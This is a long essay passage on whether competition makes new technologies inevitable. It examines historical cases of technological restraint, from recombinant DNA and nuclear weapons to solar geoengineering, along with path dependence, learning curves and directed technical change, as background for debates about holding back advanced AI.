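The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed the race model with two colleagues, has also given a reason to expect new technologies even without competition. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

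He reasons that neglected research gets easier as general knowledge and instruments improve, until it takes very little effort. If the cost of a forbidden project halved every two years, one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in twenty years and about $1,000 in forty. Governments can watch the few organizations able to spend $1 billion, but they can't watch everyone who could afford a $1,000 project.

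Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. Some capabilities may be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time, or people may never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent ban on one field would therefore be a counterexample if it kept an important capability out of reach. Such a ban would not count as research "effectively ceasing", because that condition is about research as a whole.

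The conjecture also sets no dates, so no delay could refute it. It concerns capabilities, not their use. Bostrom says people may obtain a capability and never use it, and that the outcome may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws in force at the time. Airlines once flew passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but they stopped in 2003. Biologists may one day be able to make a mirror bacterium, and this would satisfy the conjecture even if nobody ever made one.

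### When the advantage is slow, shared or illusory

Even where competition is fierce, the advantage from a new technology may take a long time to appear. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, have deeper military effects than narrow ones such as the aircraft carrier. General-purpose technologies tend to spread slowly because people have to rebuild so much else around them. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. A country that had waited ten years would probably have lost little if it trained electrical engineers in the meantime.

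Countries can often share in the advantages of a technology they didn't invent. Milner and Solstad note that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. A country that refuses to develop a technology may therefore lose little, as long as it can import the result, while one that refuses to use it may lose a lot. But this doesn't help anyone who wants the technology not to exist, because somebody else still has to develop it. Military advantages can also cancel out. If two rivals both pay for the same weapon, neither gains an advantage over the other.

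Some of the advantages expected from new technology never appear. The military historian Trevor Dupuy found that armies tended to offset more lethal weapons by changing how they fought. The Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, thinks robotics and AI are more likely to follow this pattern than to produce decisive victories. That forecast is based on older wars and may not hold for machines that plan as well as shoot. Still, governments have often overestimated what they would lose by abstaining. The United States gave up its supersonic airliner in 1971, and American companies continued to dominate the market for large airliners for decades.

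States also decide what firms may compete over. If a government bans only the domestic production of something, foreign firms can take over the business, but if it bans the sale or use of the product, they lose that market too, as when the ban on overland supersonic flight applied to Concorde. The bigger a country's market, the more its rules on sale and use affect what firms elsewhere find worth making. Such bans work poorly for technologies that governments want for themselves, such as weapons, because the makers don't need other customers.

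No government stands above the states, so they can't escape their rivalry in the same way, but they do affect how intense it is. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that technology changes world politics and that world politics also changes the pace of technology. If so, a treaty or better relations between two rivals can weaken the pressure that supposedly leaves them no choice.

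### Whether societies can coordinate better

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied more broadly to Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who had compared humanity to a stream running downhill. He objected that they leave no room for changes in how large groups make decisions. Kulveit agrees that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he thinks societies are coming to act more deliberately, and that a sufficiently deliberate civilization could choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless.

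Kulveit's reply weakens any argument that only projects past failures into the future. Japan in 1853 could not appeal to an international court or join an arms control treaty, whereas countries now have thousands of treaties and many bodies that check compliance. But he offers little evidence that coordination is growing fast enough to matter. Treaties also work less well when a technology advances quickly, because the parties have more trouble seeing violations and less time to respond.

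Heilbroner made a similar forecast in 1967. He thought free markets were losing their hold and societies would become much more organized and deliberately controlled. Within fifteen years, the governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan were giving more decisions back to markets. Societies can evidently lose the means of guiding technology as well as gain them. A well-coordinated society might also decide it wants the technology, and build it sooner than a divided one could.

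## Technologies that were delayed or refused

If competition always forced societies to adopt useful technologies, people would rarely have refused one. Two research projects have looked for such refusals. AI Impacts, a small group that studies how AI may develop, runs one of them, the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have directly affected them. It excludes cases such as a firm dropping a product for fear of lawsuits, because the firm is only protecting itself.

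The researchers find candidate technologies by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then pick a promising one and work out how much value people gave up and why. Jeffrey Heninger has completed three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value given up at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century for solar geoengineering, a similar sum in total for human challenge trials during the Covid-19 pandemic, and, for nuclear power, $1 billion to $10 billion a year and thousands of lives. The list also has eleven uninvestigated candidates, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

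In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then expose them to the disease, which is faster than waiting for people to catch it. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that such trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by two months. The pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months, so two months of it cost roughly $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion. A study reported in Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimated a gain of one to eight months.

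The two-month estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. But Heninger also writes that preparation takes at least eight months. Preparation that began in January 2020 would have ended in September at the earliest, and a two-month trial would have ended in November, when Pfizer announced its results. The trial would therefore have saved time only if researchers had prepared much faster than usual, or before the pandemic.

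The case still helps explain how restraint can work. Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions of dollars more by selling a vaccine two months earlier, and 38,000 people had offered to take part in trials, but medical ethics boards could refuse to allow them. Board members have strong reason to be cautious because they take the blame if a volunteer dies and get little credit if a vaccine arrives early. Both companies worked under similar rules, so neither had to fear that the other would gain by ignoring them.

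Rick Korzekwa thinks the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* show that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young. His main doubt is about who could have captured the value. Nuclear plants give a country cleaner air, but the company that builds them can't charge for it. This doubt is serious because Kurzweil's economic imperative works only through gains that a firm or government can keep.

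Maas searched more broadly and collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment. He gave each a rating, which he calls subjective, for how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons carry over to advanced AI. Many of the cases still need much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of the 160. For example, English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material.

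Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time often expected. He warns against applying this record directly to AI. Some of the refused technologies needed long development before there was anything to sell, whereas AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it, much as Kurzweil predicted.

Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because both start from cases in which people held back. Nobody has made a matching list of cases in which people went ahead instead.

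### Recombinant DNA and biological weapons

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. The method promised new medicines and great scientific prestige. It also worried some of the people using it, because planned experiments would put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years because no harm had appeared.

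The pause lasted about seven months, and by 1982 Americans could buy human insulin made by bacteria. Most of the scientists wanted to resume work and soon did, so Asilomar is weak evidence that scientists can forgo something valuable. It is better evidence that they can change how they work. The guidelines were less strict for synthetic DNA than for natural human genes, which helped the young company Genentech, while a rival team from Harvard had to fly to a British military laboratory for strong enough containment.

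Biological weapons also appealed to generals because they are cheap to make and a small quantity could in theory kill the population of a city. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them worldwide but provided for no inspections. Within two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

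The United States kept to the ban on germ weapons, while the Soviet Union cheated for nearly twenty years without being found out. The Soviet Union gained little by cheating. Its germ weapons won no war and gave it no visible influence, partly because it had to keep them secret. Germs are also slow and hard to aim, and they may infect the army that uses them. The United States could give them up without much fear because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

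### Chlorofluorocarbons and nuclear power

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they don't burn and have low toxicity. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. After British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which first required cuts and later a phase-out. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to switch to other chemicals, and every member of the United Nations has now joined.

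Cheating did occur. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities acted. Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the open air, but a germ weapons laboratory may look much like a vaccine plant from outside.

Countries with similar needs made different choices about nuclear power. France committed to it after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets roughly 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed all their plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring it back, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Germany decided to phase out its reactors the same year and closed the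 last of them in April 2023.

The United States never banned nuclear power. According to Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (AI Impacts, 2023), American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much and took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and companies then almost stopped ordering them. Heninger mainly blames safety rules, especially ones that changed during construction. Other historians also point to high interest rates, bad management and slower growth in demand for electricity, so restraint does not explain all of the decline.

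To find out what the country gave up, he supposes that better regulation would have made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and that it would have replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year:

800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

The switch would also have prevented about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. But coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so this calculation assumes that nuclear power replaces all of it. Heninger finds that replacing natural gas, which took over most of coal's lost share, would have saved almost no money directly and about 2,000 lives a year. The temptation to use nuclear power shrank as gas got cheaper. Germany's decision to close reactors cost more than its government tended to admit. Heninger cites Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, who found that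 closing half of the country's reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year and $3.4 billion a year in fuel and climate costs, while avoiding risks and waste worth $0.2 billion.

Resistance has weakened since then. Belgium repealed its phase-out in 2025, and Italy's government approved a draft law that would allow reactors again. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) links the loosening of nuclear rules to the electricity needs of AI companies, and warns that officials may come to accept more exposure to radiation. Restraint that has lasted for decades may end when demand rises.

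### Cloning and inherited gene editing

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many governments quickly banned the cloning of people, and the UN General Assembly condemned it in a non-binding declaration in 2005. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, but there is little incentive to do so, because few people want a genetic copy of anyone and the procedure is dangerous. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by the same method in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to get two live births. A doctor who tried this with women would cause many failed pregnancies, so few doctors would be willing to try it even in a country without a ban.

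Editing an embryo's genes is appealing because parents could spare their descendants an inherited disease or, one day, try to give them an advantage. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm against creating gene-edited babies did not prevent the first case but seems to have deterred imitators, since nobody has publicly claimed another such birth apart from a third child in He's own experiment.

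By 2025 companies were testing that norm. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, raised about $30 million, some of it from technology billionaires, to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar aims. Three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium that May, before Preventive announced its funding. Since late 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, through a clause it must renew with each budget. Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. The norm held that year, but investors had never before put so much money into ending it. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one, so the companies' market is small unless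 they sell enhancement.

### Solar geoengineering

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight, but no country has tried this. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at about a thousand times as much by mid-century.

For three decades climate scientists had a norm against discussing solar geoengineering, and they published only one or two papers a year on it. Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, broke the norm in 2006 with an essay in favour of studying it, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Opponents have had more success against outdoor experiments. A British team cancelled a test in 2012, and Harvard researchers abandoned theirs in 2024, three years after the Saami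 Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, helped to stop a trial flight in Sweden. Heninger thinks that governments won't use the technology without such tests, so by blocking small experiments a few campaigners may have prevented its use altogether.

A simpler explanation is that countries have so far had little incentive to spray. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain on the order of $10 billion a year, so it would keep at most 1 percent of the benefit and take all of the blame if the rains failed somewhere. Korzekwa also points out that global warming has not yet become very costly, and that a country could begin spraying within a few years of deciding that it had. He finds the lack of research more surprising than the lack of deployment.

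The risks are also in dispute. Heninger considers them much smaller than those of unchecked warming, whereas *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) asks whether they could be greater. If a war or an economic collapse grounded the aircraft, much of the warming the particles had masked would return within a few years. A government that held back for this reason would be acting sensibly for its own safety, which AI Impacts' definition would not count as resisting a temptation.

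Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) finds that people increasingly present geoengineering as an emergency remedy. Funding has followed, and in May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research that includes plans for small outdoor experiments. Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million that October. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, had been releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide and selling "cooling credits" since 2022, though it released far too little of the gas to affect the climate.

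Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and in 2025 Florida made it a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Much of the support for these laws came from people who mistakenly believe that aircraft are already spraying them with chemicals. The bans are binding despite this, but they may not survive if their supporters lose interest. State laws also can't stop a foreign government from using the technology, and because its effects would spread through the stratosphere, Florida would be cooled too. In *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, Möller and Young call for researchers to pay more attention to rivalry between states over the technology.

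### What the cases have in common

The table adds nuclear weapons for comparison. Most of its entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Advantage to the adopter | Substitutes | Who bears the harm | Detecting cheating | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away in 1975 | Few | Laboratory staff, then the public | Fairly easy in open science | Seven-month pause, then several years of strict rules |
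| Biological weapons | Doubtful in battle | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Enemy civilians, possibly everyone | Hard | Since 1969 in the US; Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 |
| CFCs | Moderate and immediate | Poor for many uses at first, good later | Everyone | Easy, from air samples | Since 1978 for most American spray cans, 1987 by treaty |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, after years of building | Coal and gas, now also wind and solar | Neighbours and later generations | Very easy | Since 1990 in Italy, 2023 in Germany |
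| Cloning and inherited gene editing | Small, and takes a generation | Embryo screening | The children | Hard | Since 1997 for cloning; broken in 2018 for editing |
| Solar geoengineering | Quick, but mostly goes to other countries | Cutting emissions, at much higher cost | Everyone, unevenly | Easy at full scale | No large-scale use so far |
| Nuclear weapons | Large and immediate | An ally's protection | Enemies, or everyone in a large war | Moderate | Most states since 1970, but never all |

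Barnett and colleagues reply to nearly all of these cases. They argue that a society can easily restrain a technology when an alternative works about as well for nearly the same price. They give nuclear power as an example, because people could burn coal, oil or gas instead. They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say that it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, they expect every attempt to prevent it to fail.

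The table largely supports them. It contains no technology that offered a quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantage and that the whole world still refused. Challenge trials are not an exception. Two months were worth a great deal in a pandemic, but ordinary trials were a good substitute and took only four months.

The restrictions on CFCs are harder to explain by the availability of substitutes, because for many uses good substitutes were not on the market when governments began to act. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when it saw no market for them, and stepped it up again once regulation looked likely. So a substitute is sometimes missing because the original technology has not been restricted. Drago makes the same point about renewable energy, which governments subsidized for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Someone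 who wants to stop a dangerous technology can therefore start by paying for a safer one that does the same job, though this will not work if the danger and the usefulness come from the same property.

The rule also needs a limit on what counts as a substitute. If any alternative qualifies, however serious its drawbacks, the rule will fit every refusal in history. Germans could replace their reactors only by accepting about a thousand extra deaths a year, which is a lot of harm for a substitute that is supposed to work about as well.

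Barnett and colleagues add three cases in which control failed. Catholic rulers censored printing but couldn't stop Protestantism, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery but smugglers carried the designs abroad, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s until the software spread over the internet. These cases illustrate how hard it is to contain something that already exists and that people can copy cheaply, but they don't show that it's impossible to hold back an expensive technology before anyone has built it.

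### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing else can do what they do. The history of the bomb's invention supports their view. The United States built it within four years of deciding to try, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe, who describe the years just after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The one early chance to prevent it was the Baruch Plan for international control. The plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspections of other countries were working, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

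Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than informed people expected. In 1960 the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that China and several other states would have nuclear bombs within six years, and that some of the bombs would go off within ten unless the arms race stopped. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. China tested a bomb in 1964, but only six or seven countries had nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Nine have them now, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

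According to Verfassungsblog, states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If the nine present nuclear powers account for one programme each, between 71 and 76 percent ended without a lasting arsenal. This share is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems because it includes countries that only considered a programme, and a country gives up little by dropping an idea after a feasibility study. Others gave up much more. Sweden had a serious programme and ended it around 1970. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart, and Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory.

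The substitutes rule partly explains these countries' decisions. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them, and an ally's bomb is a fairly good substitute for one's own. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programs by threatening to withdraw its support. South Africa dismantled its arsenal as the Cold War was ending and the threats around it were fading. Sweden's decision is harder to explain because it had no formal ally and was close to the Soviet Union, although its leaders probably expected American help in a war.

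These countries still gave up something valuable. An ally may not keep its promise, and the assurances Ukraine received about its borders in 1994 did not prevent Russia from invading. Ukraine's experience will make the next government less willing to disarm. But for half a century, despite military competition, dozens of states that could have built the most powerful weapon in existence decided not to, under a mixture of treaties, inspections, pressure and protection.

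Whether partial restraint counts as success depends on how much of a technology it takes to do harm. Two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the danger. A world with nine nuclear-armed states is much safer than one with thirty, but those nine could still destroy most of the world's large cities. If a single example of a technology could cause a global disaster, as Korzekwa fears may be true of powerful AI, then even the past fifty years' record of restraint would not be good enough.

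A country that gives up a weapon also keeps the knowledge of how to make it. In *Technically Lost*, Maas searched for technologies that people had once mastered and then lost for good, and found surprisingly few. Skills can fade, however, even in rich countries with complete archives. American weapons makers forgot how to produce Fogbank, a secret material in some of their warheads, during the late 1980s and had to relearn it in the 2000s. A country that closes its laboratories can reopen them, but this may take years, which could give other governments time to respond.

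### Missing refusals and false ones

Historians can easily miss a refusal, because a machine that nobody built leaves at most a proposal in an archive. Edward Teller proposed a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built, and few people have heard of it. Maas therefore suspects that his 160 cases are an undercount. He adds that when a state gives up a technology for moral or political reasons, later writers tend to assume that it would never have worked.

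Other collections of cases are biased in the opposite direction. The technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past thousand years and found about 40. *The Futility of Prohibition* argues that bans only postpone technologies and that they have been getting shorter. Ming China restricted ocean-going ships for three centuries, while recent bans on Kelly's chart ended much sooner. But the chart includes only bans that have ended, so a ban that started twenty years ago can appear on it only if it lasted less than twenty years.

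This alone would produce the trend he found. Suppose that bans in every period last 100 years on average, with the same chance of ending in any year. Someone who looks at bans that began *T* years ago, and counts only those that are over, will find an average length of

100 − T / (e^(T/100) − 1)

By this calculation, bans that began 500 years ago appear to have lasted about 97 years and bans that began 20 years ago just under 10, although nothing about the bans has changed. Kelly may still be right that bans now fail faster, but to show it he would have to count the ones still in force, such as those on CFCs and biological weapons.

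The opposite mistake is to count a technology as refused when it lost on its merits. Maas lists early electric cars, which were about as common as petrol cars in America around 1900. He attributes their decline to culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Critics of his list strongly doubt this because the batteries were heavy, ran down quickly and stayed poor for most of the century. A defender replied that culture and engineering are hard to separate. People thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made short trips and needed no hand crank, and more buyers would have attracted more investment in batteries. That is possible, but batteries improved roughly fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, and a change of taste in 1910 could hardly have closed such a gap. Electric cars probably lost because they were worse at what most drivers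 wanted.

Calling a technology "abandoned" can mislead, because some countries may give it up while its use grows worldwide. In an interview with Maastricht University (2019), the researcher Koretsky included coal among the technologies that people have successfully given up. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, but the world burned more coal that year than ever before.

One way to identify a real refusal is to find a similar society that adopted the technology and benefited from it. By this standard, Italy refused nuclear power. Its neighbor France built dozens of reactors in about fifteen years and has run them for decades, and Italy has bought some of their electricity ever since.

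## How policy and early choices change what gets invented

Italian voters rejected nuclear power outright. A society can also change which technologies it gets by making some more profitable than others, while leaving inventors free to work on whatever they like. Competition then helps steer technological change, because firms follow their customers towards a different product. This can work only if more than one technology could meet the same need, and it achieves much more if the effect lasts after the financial incentives end.

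### How a small lead can decide the outcome

In what economists call a path-dependent process, the outcome depends on early events because whichever option gets ahead becomes cheaper or more useful. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Neither side is better, but once one side gains a large enough lead by chance, all the other drivers choose it too.

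Arthur's formal model has two technologies, A and B, and a long queue of buyers who each choose once. Half the buyers (type R) naturally prefer A, the other half (type S) naturally prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Their payoffs also depend on *n*, the number of people who have already chosen each technology:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyers | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
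| S buyers | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here *a* and *b* are what each technology is worth to a buyer by itself, while *r* and *s* are what each earlier adopter adds. For hydroelectric power *r* and *s* would be negative, since each new dam has to use a worse site, and the two technologies would share the market. If *r* and *s* are positive, R buyers give up on A as soon as

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r

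and S buyers give up on B when A has a large enough lead.

Suppose buyers choose between two technologies. Each buyer values their preferred one by 10 more than the other, and every earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. At first everyone follows their own taste, so the lead moves up or down by one at random with each purchase. Once either technology leads by 11, all later buyers choose it. Reaching that lead takes 121 buyers on average. Someone who knew all the costs and tastes in advance could still only guess which technology would win.

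Early intervention is cheap in this model. If a government bought the first five units of B, B's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 73 percent. A subsidy of just over 10 per buyer would persuade everyone to choose B, and the government could stop paying after eleven buyers. But once A led by 100, even the buyers who prefer B would each need a subsidy of more than 90 to choose it. Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo such a lock-in.

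The result depends on the benefits of popularity continuing to grow. If they levelled off at less than 10, R buyers would stay with A, S buyers would stay with B, and both technologies would survive. Arthur also assumed that nobody owns either technology. The owner of the better technology might sell it at a loss until it got ahead, and inferior technologies would then win less often.

### The QWERTY keyboard

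*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the most famous example of path dependence, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its metal typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, and he spent years rearranging the keys to prevent this. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. Its mechanics put all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in one row so that salesmen could impress customers by typing the name quickly.

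At the start of the 1880s Americans owned about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam and came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. But the inventors of touch typing adapted it to Remington's QWERTY layout late in that decade. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had those machines. Retraining a typist also cost more than changing a keyboard, so between 1895 and 1905 the main rival manufacturers began offering QWERTY too.

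David believed that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". August Dvorak had helped design a different keyboard, patented in 1932, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had measured its two groups of typists differently, and that Dvorak, who stood to gain from the result, was a naval officer at the time and had probably been involved. They gave more weight to a 1956 government test by Earle Strong. The typists he retrained on the Dvorak keyboard needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed, and further practice then helped them less than it helped typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Strong wasn't neutral either, since he had openly opposed new keyboards.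 Later studies mostly put Dvorak's advantage at a few percent.

If switching keyboards makes a typist 5 percent faster and retraining takes 100 hours, the typist recovers the time after roughly 2,000 hours of typing. That is about a year for a full-time typist and many years for most other people, most of whom are right not to retrain. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that an outcome is a market failure only if somebody could have known of a better one and switched to it at a net gain. By that standard, QWERTY probably isn't a market failure. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) goes further, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

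QWERTY is still good evidence that a design can outlive its purpose, because phones use it even though they have no typebars. Whether such persistence does much harm is a separate question, and David admitted that his story could not show how common such persistence is. Railways may be a better example. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines share it. In British trials in 1845, engines on the Great Western's wide track outperformed those on the narrower gauge. But the narrower gauge already had about seven times as much track, and the Great Western gave up its last wide line in 1892.

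### Learning curves and solar power

Many technologies get cheaper as people make more of them. The usual formula is

C = C₀ × (1 − L)^(log₂(X / X₀))

Here *X* is cumulative output, meaning everything producers have made so far, and C₀ is the cost when cumulative output was X₀. *L* is the learning rate, the share by which the cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output.

Take a newcomer that costs four times as much as the established technology and has a learning rate of 20 percent. It draws level after *n* doublings, where

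0.8^n = 1/4

n = ln 4 / ln 1.25 ≈ 6.2

Producers have to make about 74 times as much as they had made at the start, since 6.2 doublings multiply output by 2^6.2. Over those doublings, buyers pay about 41 percent more than they would have for the established technology. If buyers stop paying extra after four doublings, the new technology is still 64 percent more expensive and most of the market goes back to the established one.

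These results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a learning rate of 10 percent, the new technology needs about 13 doublings of cumulative production, or a 9,100-fold increase. If the learning rate is 20 percent but the established technology halves its own cost in the meantime, the new technology needs a 640-fold increase. A private company seldom pays for all of this production, because its rivals can copy much of what it learns.

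Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in 1976, in 2019 dollars. The price was about $5 in 2000, $2 in 2010 and 38 cents in 2019, and in 2025 Chinese factories were exporting panels for roughly 10 cents a watt. The price has fallen by 20 percent or a little more with each doubling of cumulative capacity.

The first buyers of solar cells had no good alternative. Satellites have carried the cells since 1958, and in the 1970s oil companies put panels on offshore platforms. After the 1973 oil crisis, the American government paid for research and bought panels in bulk. Japan began subsidizing rooftop panels in 1994. A German law of 2000 guaranteed owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, many times the wholesale price of electricity, and German customers paid for it through their bills. Chinese companies built large factories to meet this demand,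 helped by cheap loans and local governments, and China later became the largest buyer. Most of the big German manufacturers went bankrupt, and the rest of the world now uses technology whose progress German customers largely paid for.

The 10-cent price is somewhat misleading, because China had built too many factories and most of its large manufacturers were losing money. It's also hard to tell how much of the progress the purchases caused, since falling prices also increase sales. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) broke down the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 and found that research contributed most. Larger factories became almost as important after 2001, while practice in making panels mattered less. They still considered subsidies key, because a growing market gave companies reason to pay for research and larger factories.

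Solar power would probably have become cheap eventually without subsidies, but much later. If solar panels had been sold only for satellites, oil platforms and similar uses after 2000, and cumulative output had grown by 15 percent a year, the price would have taken about 56 years to fall from $5 to 40 cents at a learning rate of 20 percent. With the subsidies, the same fall took about 19 years.

### Why inventors follow prices and customers

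The theory of directed technical change, which the economist Daron Acemoglu developed from the late 1990s, uses two main forces to explain which technologies inventors choose to work on. The price effect draws them towards whatever is scarce and expensive, since people pay more to save on it. The market-size effect favours whatever is plentiful, since an invention that helps a million workers has more buyers than one that helps a thousand.

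These forces can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that inventors can help either of two groups of workers, *Z* and *L*, and that the technology for each group is equally advanced. Leaving out constants, the profit from inventing for *Z* relative to inventing for *L* is

(Z / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

where σ measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other. If *Z* is four times as numerous and σ is 2, inventing for *Z* is twice as profitable, so market size wins. If σ is 0.5, inventing for *Z* is only a quarter as profitable, because the small group has become a costly bottleneck.

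There is decent evidence for both effects. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004) used changes in the age of the American population to estimate that a 1 percent larger potential market led to 4 to 6 percent more new drugs in a category. Labour became scarcer on American farms after 1964, when the government ended a programme that had admitted nearly half a million seasonal workers from Mexico. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that farmers adopted machines where they could, and that American farm workers' wages did not rise noticeably. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) cites their work as an example of automation absorbing a change in labour supply. Some of those machines already existed, however, so this case is better evidence about adoption than about invention.

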